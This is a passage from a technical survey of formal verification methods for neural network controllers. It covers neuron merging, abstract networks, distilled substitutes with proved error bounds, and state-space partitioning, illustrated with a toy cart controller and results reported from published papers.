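Without the multiplication, the abstraction would be unsound. Suppose an input of 1 reaches the output through two hidden neurons and every weight is 1, so the output is 2. The hull of the two outgoing weights is 1, and if the merged neuron had that weight, the network would output 1. Since the merged neuron replaces two neurons, its outgoing weight has to be 2.

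In the cart's controller, 0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.25·ReLU(x − 1), both hidden neurons have incoming weight 1, and their biases are 0 and −1. The merged neuron therefore has incoming weight 1, bias interval [−1, 0] and outgoing weight 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, and the abstract controller returns the set

N̂(x) = {0.5·ReLU(x + b) : −1 ≤ b ≤ 0}.

This is the interval from 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) to 0.5·ReLU(x). One-sided merging needed two networks to produce these two bounds, but here one network produces both and so proves that the cart stays in [0, 2]. At x = 2 the interval is [0.5, 1], and b = −0.5 gives the real move of 0.75 metres. At x = 0.5 the real move is 0.125 metres, which requires b = −0.25. The abstract network has to return a set because no single b reproduces the controller at every state.

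Interval merging also works in a first hidden layer with negative inputs, where one-sided merging can fail. The sum ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−4x), which violated the one-sided bound at x = −1, becomes 2·ReLU(wx) with w in [−4, −1]. At x = −1 this gives the interval [2, 8], which contains the true output of 5.

The method also doesn't need the preliminary step that copies neurons according to their effect on the output. The drawback is that it can group neurons with opposite effects. For example, when x ≥ 0, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) describes a controller whose action rises with x and then saturates at 1. Merging its two neurons gives an outgoing weight interval of [−2, 2]. At x = 10 the real output is 1, because two large values mostly cancel, but the abstract output can be anything from −20 to 20.

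### Why the average is enough

The soundness proof rests on an average. Suppose a group has n neurons with values v₁, …, vₙ and weights w₁, …, wₙ to some later neuron, which therefore receives Σ wᵢvᵢ from the group. Let the merged neuron take the average value v̄. To pass on the same total, it needs the weight

w = (Σ wᵢvᵢ) / v̄ = n · Σ wᵢ·(vᵢ / Σ vⱼ).

The fractions vᵢ / Σ vⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1, so w is n times a weighted average of the original weights. It therefore lies between n·min wᵢ and n·max wᵢ, which is exactly the scaled interval. (If all the values are zero, any weight will do.)

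The merged neuron must also be able to take the value v̄. Its incoming weights and bias can be any mixture of those in the group, so its total input can take any value between the smallest and largest totals in the group. ReLU is continuous, so the neuron's output can take any value between the corresponding outputs, including the group's average output, v̄. Repeating this argument layer by layer gives weights that reproduce the original network's output.

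The guarantee holds for every input to a ReLU network, but it depends on the values vᵢ being non-negative. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the averaging lemma for all real numbers, but it is false in that form. For example, the values 2 and −1 with weights 1 and 0 give a total of 2, but their average is 0.5, so the required weight is 4, which lies outside [0, 2]. Their theorem still holds because the method merges only hidden neurons, whose values are never negative in a ReLU network. The error does matter for activation functions that can output negative values.

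### Computing the output range

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal find the output range by mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints when some of the variables must be whole numbers. If every weight were a variable, the constraints would multiply unknown weights by unknown neuron values and would no longer be linear. They avoid these products by using only the ends of the intervals. When the incoming values xₛ are non-negative, a neuron's total input can lie anywhere between

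L = Σ wₛˡ·xₛ + bˡ and U = Σ wₛᵘ·xₛ + bᵘ,

where l and u mark the lower and upper ends. For the neuron's output y, the program adds a variable q, which is 0 or 1, and the constraints

L ≤ y, 0 ≤ y, y ≤ U + Mq, y ≤ M(1 − q),

where M is a constant larger than any value that can occur in the network. If q = 0, y lies between L and U. If q = 1, the neuron outputs zero, which is possible only if L ≤ 0. A solver then minimises and maximises each output of the network.

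The encoding is wrong for negative inputs, although the abstraction itself handles them correctly. With w in [−4, −1] and x = −1, L is 4 and U is 1, so no y satisfies the constraints. The program then excludes real behaviour, and a verifier could wrongly treat the lack of a solution as a proof of safety. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state the encoding without restricting it to non-negative inputs. The precautions that make one-sided merging safe for negative inputs also prevent this error.

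### Size against precision

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal report results for one ACAS Xu network in detail and mention similar behaviour on several others. They merged neurons at random into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 groups (presumably in each layer of 50) and repeated every setting 30 times. Gurobi, a commercial solver, finished on the merged networks but not on the unmerged one. Its running time rose steeply beyond a certain number of groups. More groups gave a lower, and so tighter, upper bound on the output, and the first few increases improved it most. The bound also depended on which neurons were grouped together. With only two groups, it varied by a factor of 2 between random runs.

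Coarse merging gives loose bounds partly because the scaling of the weights compounds from layer to layer. If 25 neurons have outgoing weights between −0.1 and 0.1, the merged neuron's outgoing weight can be anything from −2.5 to 2.5, and the next merged layer widens the resulting range again.

The experiment shows a trade-off, but it does not show that any of the settings is precise enough to verify a controller. Gurobi never found the true range, so the distance between it and the bounds is unknown. The lower bound was 0 in every run, which is uninformative because Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's definition also applies ReLU to the output neuron, so its value cannot be negative. Random grouping probably also understates what the method can do, and they leave better grouping strategies to future work.

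### Other sets of weights

*Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) extends the construction to other kinds of weight set and other activation functions. It replaces each weight matrix with a set of matrices. This set belongs to an abstract domain, which is a family of sets that a program can represent. Intervals are one such domain. Octagons also bound the sum and difference of any two weights, and polyhedra allow any linear inequalities between weights. Because all three domains are convex, the algorithm only has to enclose the finitely many matrices in which a single neuron represents each group.

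One of their networks shows what the more precise domains can add. It has hidden neurons h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x) and outputs y₁ = h₁ + h₂, y₂ = h₁ and y₃ = h₂, so y₁ always equals y₂ + y₃. If the verifier merges the hidden neurons with interval weights, the outgoing weight is 2 for y₁ and anything in [0, 2] for y₂ and for y₃. The abstract network can then make y₂ and y₃ both equal to y₁, which never happens in the original unless all three are zero. An octagon can preserve the relation between the outputs by requiring the weights for y₂ and y₃ to add up to 2. For a controller that steers and brakes at once, such a relation could rule out combinations of actions that the real network never takes. Sotoudeh and Thakur provide code but no verification experiments, so it is unclear whether the added precision justifies the computation these sets require.

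### Which activation functions allow merging

Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that merging is sound for every network and every grouping of hidden neurons if the activation function σ meets two conditions:

- σ never outputs a negative number.
- For any inputs a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, there is some b between a₁ and aₙ at which σ(b) equals the average of σ(a₁), …, σ(aₙ).

The second condition is called the weakened intermediate value property, and every continuous function has it. In the averaging argument, the first condition keeps the fractions vᵢ / Σ vⱼ non-negative, and the second lets the merged neuron take the average value.

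They also prove partial converses, for weight domains at least as precise as intervals. If σ takes both positive and negative values, or lacks the second property, then for some network and some grouping the merged network does not contain the original. Merging may still be sound for particular networks that use such a function. The theorems do not cover the case where σ is never positive, but the averaging argument does, since the fractions are also non-negative when all the values are negative or zero. Merging is therefore sound for all networks exactly when σ has the second property and never takes both signs.

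Leaky ReLU, a common variant of ReLU, breaks the sign condition. It returns z when z ≥ 0 and a fixed fraction of z otherwise, here one half. If the hidden neurons of the three-output network use it instead of ReLU, their values at x = 1 are 1 and −0.5, and the outputs are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The merged network computes y₂ and y₃ by multiplying its single hidden value by weights between 0 and 2, so these outputs can never have opposite signs. A verifier that checks the merged network for an input where y₂ is positive and y₃ is negative will return "unsatisfiable", although x = 1 produces such outputs in the original network.

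An activation function with a jump can break the other condition. Let σ(z) be z for z ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise, and consider σ(x) + σ(−x). At x = 1 the sum is 1, but the merged network computes 2·σ(w) with w in [−1, 1], which is either 0 or 2 and never 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest letting the abstract activation return any value across the jump, so that it can return the average of the original activations.

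They handle hidden values that change sign by shifting them. If the activations are never below −c on some input region, adding c to every hidden value and correcting for it in the next layer's biases makes the hidden values nonnegative there without changing the function the network computes. On [−1, 1], the Leaky ReLU example needs c = 0.5, which turns the hidden values at x = 1 into 1.5 and 0. Their average is 0.75, which weights of 2 and 0 turn back into 1.5 and 0. Subtracting 0.5 from each recovers the outputs 1 and −0.5.

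The hyperbolic tangent never falls below −1, so c = 1 works for all inputs. Leaky ReLU has no lower bound, so c depends on the chosen region, and the guarantee holds only in that region. Shifting can also make the abstraction looser, because the uncertainty in each weight multiplies a larger hidden value.

### Using the neurons' behaviour on a given input set

Merging by weights ignores which states the controller can encounter. Two neurons with very different weights may have outputs that hardly vary over those states, so replacing them with constants would lose little accuracy. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, instead compute a range for each neuron's output over a given input set. If the ranges of several neurons all lie within a tolerance δ of a common value, those neurons form a "merge bucket". The method deletes them,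 multiplies their ranges by their outgoing weights and adds the results to the next layer's biases. These biases become intervals, while the remaining weights are still ordinary numbers.

The deleted neurons' real contribution lies in those intervals whatever their activation function, so the method needs no condition on signs or averages. But the guarantee holds only on the input set for which the verifier computed the ranges. The same limit applies to Liu and colleagues' Freeze operation, which keeps only one end of each range.

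The error in Ladner and Althoff's method depends on how narrow the neurons' ranges are, not on how similar the neurons are, although they describe the method as merging similar neurons. Their formula uses each neuron's own range and never the common value, so two deleted neurons add the same error whether or not they share a bucket. Narrow ranges are common with sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off near 0 and 1. In a digit-recognition network with six layers of 200 neurons, they found that many neurons had outputs close to 0 or 1 for a given image.

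For the cart on [0, 2], deleting the second neuron gives the abstract controller 0.25·ReLU(x) + [0, 0.25]. Its upper bound is the same as the one from Freeze, so the safety proof again fails at the wall. On the smaller set [1.8, 2], the neuron's range is [0.8, 1] and the abstract controller is 0.25·ReLU(x) + [0.2, 0.25]. This set of actions is 0.05 metres wide, compared with 0.5 metres with interval weights. The method therefore suits analyses that follow small sets of states through the loop. A reduction computed for one region remains valid while the loop stays there, but the tightest reductions require new ranges at each step. Ladner and Althoff compute the reduced network while they propagate the input set through the layers, and report that verification time falls roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

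A solver for ordinary networks can handle interval biases with little change. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, which proposes checkable proofs for such reductions, describes two encodings for the solver Marabou. One replaces each equation that contains an interval bias with two inequalities. The other gives the neuron an extra input confined to the bias interval. With the second encoding, the merged cart controller becomes the ordinary network 0.5·ReLU(x + p), with p in [−1, 0].

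Some neurons can be removed without losing precision. A ReLU neuron that is inactive throughout the input set contributes zero, and one that is always active computes a linear function that later layers can absorb. On [1, 2], both neurons in the cart's controller are active, so the controller computes 0.5x − 0.25. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) uses bound propagation to find these stable neurons and removes them without changing the network's behaviour. Several existing verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, run faster on the smaller network.

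### Similarity on samples, and similarity that can be proved

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) compares neurons by their values on a finite set of sample inputs and groups similar ones using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. In each group it keeps the neuron closest to the centre, deletes the others and adds their outgoing weights to that neuron's. The result is an ordinary network without interval weights. If the neurons in each group have identical values on every sample, the smaller network gives the same outputs as the original on those samples.

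A verifier can sometimes tell from the weights alone that neurons agree on all inputs. They must agree if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group of neurons already known to be equal. Such a grouping is a form of bisimulation, an equivalence between parts of a system that behave alike. Merging the neurons and adding up their outgoing weights then leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Exact duplicates are probably rare in trained networks, but in an approximate version the neurons may differ slightly and the verifier bounds the resulting error. In the cart's controller, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1) never differ by more than 1. If the verifier keeps only ReLU(x), with outgoing weight 0.5, the action is too large by at most 0.25 metres at any x.

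Agreement on samples gives no such guarantee, so Ashok and colleagues add a check called lifting. They run DeepPoly, a verifier based on bound propagation, on the small network for all inputs near a sample. They then widen its bounds at each layer by the distance between each neuron and the one that replaced it. However, they measure this distance only on the samples, and the neurons may be further apart on other inputs. Suppose the only sample for the cart is x = 0, where both neurons output zero. The recorded distance is then zero, and the method may keep ReLU(x − 1), which gives the controller 0.5·ReLU(x − 1). For inputs up to 2, this controller outputs at most 0.5 and the widening adds nothing, but the real cart moves 0.75 metres at x = 2. Lifting is a proof only if the distances hold over the whole region of inputs.

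Their simpler error formula for perturbed inputs has a different flaw. It multiplies the signed weight matrices, so for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) the product is zero and the formula predicts no change, but when x rises from 0.5 to 0.7, so does the output. Using the absolute values of the weights would give a valid but looser bound.

Lifting allowed little reduction, even with distances measured only on samples. On a digit-recognition network with six layers of 300 neurons, DeepPoly alone verified 197 of 200 images in 48 minutes. After Ashok and colleagues removed 14.7 per cent of the neurons, the whole procedure, including lifting, verified 195 images in 36 minutes. With 18.1 per cent removed it verified 63 images, and with 19.4 per cent removed it verified none, although DeepPoly still verified the reduced network itself for 196 images.

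Much larger reductions were possible when the small network only had to remain accurate. In a network with six layers of 1,000 neurons, Ashok and colleagues removed 61.7 per cent of the neurons and lost 0.01 per cent in test accuracy. DeepPoly failed to finish on the original network within an hour but finished on the small one in under 21 minutes. Without lifting, however, that result guarantees nothing about the original network, so it applies to the deployed system only if engineers replace the original with the small network.

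## Substituting a smaller controller and bounding the difference

Merging builds the small network from the original's own neurons, so the error bound comes from the construction. A verifier can also use distillation, which trains a separate small network to imitate the controller, and then prove a bound on how much the two networks' outputs can differ. The small network can have any shape, including fewer layers, which merging does not allow. But the proof also has to cover the original network, whose size is the reason for using a substitute.

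### Measuring the difference with a combined network

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, define the model reduction precision of a controller N and a smaller network N̂ as the largest distance between their outputs over a set D of inputs:

ρ = sup ‖N(x) − N̂(x)‖ over all x in D.

Despite the name, a smaller ρ means a closer match.

To compute ρ, they place the two networks side by side in one combined network, with the same input and no weights between them. If N̂ has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values on unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other, so the combined network computes exactly N(x) − N̂(x). A reachability tool then encloses the outputs of the combined network over D. The largest norm in that enclosure is ρ, or an upper bound on it if the enclosure is loose, and either is sufficient for a safety proof.

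For the cart, take N̂(x) = 0.5·ReLU(x) again, but treat it as a trained network with no known relation to N. The combined network computes

0.25·ReLU(x) + 0.25·ReLU(x − 1) − 0.5·ReLU(x),

which is −0.25x on [0, 1] and −0.25 on [1, 2]. Hence ρ = 0.25 on [0, 2].

A low training error cannot replace this calculation. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that predicts the path of a simple nonlinear system. The network's mean squared error was 0.002, yet the verifier found 29 inputs at which the prediction error exceeded the permitted 0.1. The verifier also proved that the error was at most 0.1 on 99.03 per cent of the input region, so a failed proof can still show where the approximation is reliable.

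### The closed-loop algorithm

Once ρ is known, the verifier can use a sound abstract controller that maps each x in D to the set of all actions within ρ of N̂(x). Mathiesen and colleagues approximate plants rather than controllers, but they also treat the error as a bounded disturbance added to the small network's output.

At every sampling instant, Xiang and Shao's algorithm computes which inputs the controller can receive from the current set of states, passes those inputs through N̂, enlarges the resulting set of actions to allow for ρ, and computes where the plant can go under those actions before the next sample. The algorithm uses the original network only to calculate ρ, which they describe as a one-time offline computation.

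The published algorithm needs two corrections. First, it enlarges the actions by a ball of radius ρ/2, but the radius has to be the full ρ. At x = 2, for example, the small cart controller outputs 1, so a radius of 0.125 allows moves between 0.875 and 1.125 metres, but the real move is 0.75. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) uses the full ρ when applying the same idea to open-loop queries. Second, the algorithm doesn't check that the controller's inputs stay in D.

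The case study is an adaptive cruise controller, a network that sets a car's acceleration from five readings while the car in front brakes. The original network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons each, the substitute has two layers of five, and ρ is 1.0234. The analysis covers 3 seconds with a new action every 0.01 seconds, or 300 steps. Computation time fell from 12.355 seconds with the original network to 1.099 seconds with the substitute. In the plots, the reachable set computed with the substitute contains the one computed with the original, so halving the radius caused no visible error in this example.

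The test also had a large enough safety margin to allow a coarse bound. If the distances are in metres, the cars start at least 83 metres apart, while the safety rule requires about 52. An unwanted acceleration of 1.0234 m/s² lasting all 3 seconds would bring the cars at most 4.6 metres closer and increase the required gap by at most 4.3 metres.

### What a symmetric bound loses

The cart has no such margin at the wall. With the full radius, the verifier knows only that

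0.5x − 0.25 ≤ x⁺ ≤ 0.5x + 0.25.

The lower bound is negative whenever x is below 0.5, so the verifier raises a false alarm. But the verifier proved the cart safe with the same N̂ when it came from one-sided merging, because that merging guarantees that N never exceeds N̂.

The combined network's output ranges from −0.25 to 0, which shows that N never exceeds N̂, but taking the norm discards the sign. If the verifier keeps both ends of the range, the next position lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.25, which proves that the cart neither hits the wall nor leaves [0, 2]. Shifting N̂ down by 0.125 gives the same result with a symmetric radius of 0.125, which is half of ρ. Without the shift, that radius would be too small.

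More accurate training would not by itself remove the false alarm. The real cart stands still at the wall, but if N̂(0) = 0, a symmetric bound allows it to move forward by ρ, however small ρ is. Computing a separate bound for each region, as Mathiesen and colleagues suggest, helps everywhere except at the wall. On an interval [a, b] within [0, 2], the cart's error is at most 0.25b, so the next position is at least 0.5a − 0.25b, which is non-negative if b ≤ 2a. The intervals [1, 2], [0.5, 1], [0.25, 0.5] and so on all meet this condition, but no finite number of them reaches zero.

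Some tools compute signed bounds directly. *ReluDiff* (2020) pairs the neurons of two similar networks and bounds the difference within each pair, layer by layer. In one of its examples, the output difference lies between −0.53 and 6.81, which a symmetric bound would widen to ±6.81. Bounding the differences layer by layer also keeps errors from accumulating separately in the two networks. In an example from *NeuroDiff* (2020), bounding each network alone and then subtracting gives [−21.83, 21.12], while the layer-by-layer method gives [−3.11, 2.56].

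These gains depend on the two networks being alike. In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) compared ACAS Xu networks with pruned copies. Their tool proved 150 pairs equivalent within a given tolerance, while the general verifier α,β-CROWN proved 121. On the instances both solved, their tool was faster by a median factor of 15.4. They warn that the advantage may shrink as the weights diverge. The neurons of a small network trained from scratch have no natural match in the original, so differential verification would probably help much less there.

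Teuber and colleagues point out that when a controller scores several actions and takes the best one, two networks can be close in every output and still choose different actions. If each score may be off by up to ρ, a sound abstraction must allow every action whose score in the small network is within 2ρ of the best.

### When the bound costs less than it saves

In the worst case, bounding the difference is as hard as verifying the original, because finding an input at which two ReLU networks differ by more than a given amount is also NP-complete, as Teuber and colleagues note. The combined network is also larger than the original. The method therefore has to recover its cost through reuse, and it saves time only if

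number of analyses × time saved per analysis > time to compute ρ.

The cruise-control substitute saves 11.256 seconds per analysis. Xiang and Shao do not report how long ρ took to compute. If it took an hour, the method would save time overall only from the 320th analysis. The same bound applies to all 300 steps of a run, and it remains valid for other initial states, safety properties and plants as long as the controller's inputs stay in D. But a direct analysis passes only a small set of states through the original network at each step, while the calculation of ρ has to cover every state the loop may visit. That calculation is harder because many more neurons can switch between active and inactive on such a large set.

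Xiang and Shao's earlier experiment involved little reuse. They replaced 27 ACAS Xu networks with networks of two hidden layers of 10 neurons and checked one property on each. Verifying the small networks proved 18 of the originals safe and left nine undecided, of which six were safe and three unsafe. These nine included the five that had taken longest to verify directly, and together they account for about 1,792 of the 2,238 seconds that direct verification needed. The verifier still has to analyse them, so the method saves at most a fifth of the time, even before counting the unreported time for computing the bounds. Xiang and Shao nevertheless describe the total as significantly reduced.

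Whether a safe network passed depended on the size of its bound. Every safe network with a bound of 0.0254 or less passed, and every one with a bound of 0.0369 or more remained undecided. The small networks therefore failed mostly in the cases where a proof that took less computation would have been most useful.

Mathiesen and colleagues provide one of the few reports of how long it takes to prove the bound itself. They compressed a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons, which predicts the motion of a chaotic system with three variables, to five layers of 128. To prove that the outputs differ by at most 0.6, they divided the input region into boxes and used bound propagation to enclose the large network between linear functions in each box. Marabou then only had to compare the small network with those functions. If the linear functions were too loose to determine whether the bound held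 in a box, the box was split. The proof took 89 hours and 13 minutes and processed about 3.5 million boxes. They do not compare this with the time needed to analyze the large network directly, so it is unknown how many times the small network must be used to make up the time spent on the proof.

Engineers can avoid the bound by deploying the small network itself. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) uses distillation to obtain networks that a verifier can handle before deployment. *Cocktail* (2021) also trains its small controller to have a low Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change with the input and tends to make verification easier. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) instead converts a controller into a decision tree that behaves identically, so there is no error to bound. This made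 verification 21 times faster for a car climbing a hill, but only twice as fast for a cart balancing a pole.

### How errors build up over many steps

An error in one action changes the next state, which changes later actions. Suppose that a step of the loop with N̂ makes the distance between two states at most L times as large, and that an error of ρ in the action shifts the next state by at most bρ. Two runs from the same state, one under each controller, then differ after T steps by at most

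bρ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)).

For the cart, L is 0.5 and b is 1, so the difference never exceeds 2ρ, or 0.5 metres. If L were 1.1, the bound after 60 steps would be about 3,000 times bρ. So a small network accurate enough for a loop that draws states together may be useless for one that drives them apart. The closed-loop algorithm loosens the bound further by allowing a new worst-case error at every step, although the real difference between the two controllers' outputs at any given state is fixed.

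### Small substitutes for controllers that read images

Distillation can also change the controller's input. A camera-based controller may receive thousands of pixel values, and no equation of motion describes how those pixels change. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf et al., 2023) approximates such a controller with several small networks that read the physical state directly. The original controllers are convolutional networks that take a 64 × 64 image and a velocity. Each substitute has two layers of 20 neurons and covers part of the set of initial states. Training aims for both low imitation error and a low Lipschitz constant, and the method subdivides any region where the substitute is too inaccurate.

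These substitutes cannot replace the original on the real system, because they need exact states, which the camera does not supply. A proved bound on the difference would require a model of how the camera turns states into images, such as a generative network. Geng and colleagues therefore estimate the difference by conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not assume a particular error distribution. In each region they sample 60 random starting states, run both controllers from each, and record the largest difference along each pair of runs. They take the 58th smallest value as the bound. For a new starting state drawn at random from the same region, the difference stays below this bound with probability at least 58/61, or about 95 per cent.

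Geng and colleagues claim that, with at least 95 per cent probability, the enlarged reachable set contains the runs from all starts in the region, but their proof moves from one random start to every start without justification. Suppose that from 99 per cent of starts the two controllers produce identical runs, but from the other 1 per cent their runs end a metre apart. The 58th value is then zero unless at least three of the 60 samples fall in that 1 per cent, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. In the other 98 per cent of cases the method adds no margin, and the enlarged set is not guaranteed to contain the runs that differ.

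They tested two ways of using the bounds. One enlarges every action, as in Xiang and Shao's algorithm, and the other compares whole trajectories and enlarges the finished reachable set once. On a pendulum task with 30 steps, enlarging the actions verified 41 per cent of the truly safe regions, and enlarging the finished set verified 79 per cent. On a car that must climb a hill in 60 steps, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent. On a cart-and-pole task with only 20 steps, they were nearly equal, at 72 and 75 per cent. Three tasks are too few to isolate the effect of the horizon, but the results fit the expectation that errors in individual actions matter more over longer runs.

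Comparing whole trajectories avoids this build-up, but it requires runs of the original closed loop, so the bound does not apply to a different plant or a longer horizon. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". In their results for the hill-climbing task, about 2 per cent of the regions classified as safe using the trajectory method contained at least one simulated failure.

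## Dividing the state space into finitely many cells

Even with a smaller controller, the system has infinitely many states, and a verifier that tracks the closed loop has to compute a new set of states at every step. State abstraction leaves the network unchanged and divides the state space into finitely many cells. The cells and the possible transitions between them form a finite graph, which a computer can search completely.

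The search can cover unbounded time because even an endless run stays within the same finite set of cells. The graph can also be used to check requirements more complex than "never enter B". Manganaris and colleagues give the example of a robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of a conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. A model checker translates such a requirement into an automaton, a small machine that tracks how much of the task a run has completed, and then searches all pairs of a cell and an automaton state. If some run eventually stops returning to an office, the finite graph of pairs contains a cycle that leaves out that office, and the checker can find it.

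### Building and searching the graph

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) analyses the network and the plant separately, so its method works with any network verifier. The first four steps below follow its algorithm.

1. Divide the region D into boxes.
2. For each box, use a network verifier to find every action that the controller can take anywhere in the box. If the controller chooses from a short list, this takes one query per action. If the action is a continuous quantity, the verifier finds its minimum and maximum.
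3. Enclose all the states that the plant can reach in one step from any state in the box under any of those actions.
4. Add an edge to every box that the enclosure touches.
5. Mark every box that contains an unsafe state or from which the enclosure leaves D. Then mark every box with an edge to a marked box, and repeat until no new box qualifies.

The marking must end because there are finitely many boxes. The real loop never becomes unsafe if it starts in an unmarked box. A verifier can also search forwards from the initial boxes to find where the loop can be after each step.

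Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to do the third step. It computes with the lower and upper limits of each quantity and treats the quantities as independent. In the cell [1, 2], the controller moves the cart between 0.25 and 0.75 metres. Subtracting the largest move from the smallest position and the smallest move from the largest position gives the enclosure [0.25, 1.75]. The true image is only [0.75, 1.25], because the cart makes its largest move from the farthest position.

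An enclosure three times too wide may still be good enough. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The aircraft's state consists of its distance from the centre line and its heading error. Katz and colleagues trained a second network to generate a runway image from the state and two extra inputs, which represent variations such as the position of the painted dashes. They joined this generator to the controller and divided each state variable into 128 intervals, which gives 16,384 boxes.

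Backward marking proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The marked boxes on the runway were mostly near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn. A forward search started from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees. The set of reachable boxes shrank for 16 seconds to a small region around the centre line and then stopped changing. Because another step adds no boxes to that set, the aircraft stays in the region forever. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

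### Splitting cells until the graph is precise enough

Smaller boxes give tighter enclosures, but the size of a uniform grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A grid with 128 intervals for each of five variables has about 34 billion boxes. Verifiers therefore try to split only the boxes where verification fails.

Julian and Kochenderfer divided the state space into boxes for the mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two slopes to gain enough speed to reach the top. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the top from every starting state. An edge from a box to itself blocks this proof, so they split every box that had one until the edge disappeared.

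The same remedy works for the cart's cell [0.5, 1], which earlier prevented a proof that the cart comes within half a metre of the wall. Interval arithmetic gives this cell the successors [0.25, 0.875], which overlap it. If the verifier splits the cell into [0.5, 0.6], [0.6, 0.7], [0.7, 0.85] and [0.85, 1], the successors of [0.85, 1] are [0.6, 0.7875], and every edge from the four cells leads to a cell nearer the wall. The graph alone is then enough to prove that the cart leaves [0.5, 1] within four steps.

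The final grid for the mountain car had 341,523 boxes. They were densest where the car hardly moves in one step because its speed is close to zero, and on the part of the slope where the engine barely overcomes gravity. The forward search started with all the boxes, and the reachable set shrank until only the goal was left. This also rules out longer cycles, because boxes on a cycle would never have left the reachable set. The proof still held when a disturbance could change the car's acceleration command by up to a quarter of its full value.

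Most of the computing time went into finding the actions in each box. ReluVal, a verifier based on bound propagation, took 73 seconds, and the exact solver Reluplex took almost 16 hours. Following the reachable boxes through the graph took a couple of seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer also tried replacing the verifier with 100 random samples per box. This took 173 seconds and missed one action in one box, which is enough to make the abstraction unsound.

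### Why splitting fails at the wall

Splitting the state space into smaller cells does not help for the cart at the wall. In a cell [0, ε] with ε no greater than 1, the controller moves the cart between 0 and 0.25ε toward the wall. The true image is [0, 0.75ε], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.25ε, ε], which includes a collision however small ε is.

Like the earlier abstract controller that allowed any move in [0, 0.75], the second step of the algorithm ignores how N(x) depends on x. The abstract cart at the wall can therefore make the move that the real cart makes only from ε. Splitting the cell makes that move smaller, but the cell containing the wall always allows some forward movement.

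A single such cell prevents the verifier from proving any starting position safe, even with a million cells. The real cart approaches the wall from every starting position, so every other cell has a path to [0, ε], and backward marking marks them all.

The failure depends on there being no safety margin. On any cell [a, b] within [0, 1], interval arithmetic overestimates the true image by 0.25(b − a) at each end, so the error approaches zero as the cell shrinks. If a soft bumper allowed the cart to go one centimetre past x = 0, a cell four centimetres wide would be small enough. The cart could pass x = 0 by at most a centimetre and would then stand still, because the network outputs zero when x is negative. The taxiing aircraft has such a margin because it settles well away from the edges.

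### Asking about the cell, the network and the plant together

A verifier can preserve the link between the state and the network's output by encoding the state, the network and the plant in one query for each possible transition. For the cart, it would check whether some x in [0, ε] satisfies x − N(x) < 0. No such x exists, because x − N(x) = 0.75x, which is nonnegative on this interval, so the verifier no longer reports the false collision.

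Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, divide the state space of a robot with a LiDAR scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along a fan of laser beams. The scanner must keep a fixed heading, as on a quadrotor that does not turn. The distances depend on the robot's position in a complicated way, because a small movement can make a beam jump from one wall to another. To prevent such jumps within a cell, Sun and colleagues draw lines from every obstacle corner backwards along the beam directions and cut the floor plan along these lines. Within each resulting region, each beam hits the same edge from every position, so the LiDAR readings are a linear function of position plus a constant. They divide the remaining state variables, such as velocity, into ordinary boxes.

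For a robot with linear dynamics, the query from cell s to cell s′ asks whether there are states x in s and x′ in s′ with

x′ = Ax + B·N(d(x)),

where d(x) is the LiDAR reading at x. Their solver chooses which ReLU neurons are active and then checks by convex optimisation whether that choice is consistent with everything else. If it is not, the solver finds a small set of conflicting constraints, which rules out many other choices too. After computing the graph, they mark unsafe cells backwards as in the fifth step above.

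This precision requires one query for each pair of cells instead of one for each cell. With 12 obstacle corners and 298 beams, the floor plan has 142,487 regions, which Sun and colleagues computed in 87 seconds. These regions form about 20 billion ordered pairs, even before they are subdivided by velocity. To reduce the number of queries, Sun and colleagues first test transitions into large groups of regions. If the robot cannot enter a group, they remove all the edges into it at once.

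Sun and colleagues also work out beforehand which combinations of active neurons can occur in each region. For one network with 32 neurons, only 11 of the 4.3 billion combinations were possible. With this information, a query on a network with two layers and 22 neurons took 0.1 seconds instead of 16. Without it, the solver could not answer a single query within an hour for most of the larger networks. However, the preparation is slow. It took about three and a half hours for one region and a network with 182 neurons, although the verifier can reuse the result for every transition out of that region. They time each stage separately, so their experiments do not show how long a complete proof would take.

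### Controllers that act more often

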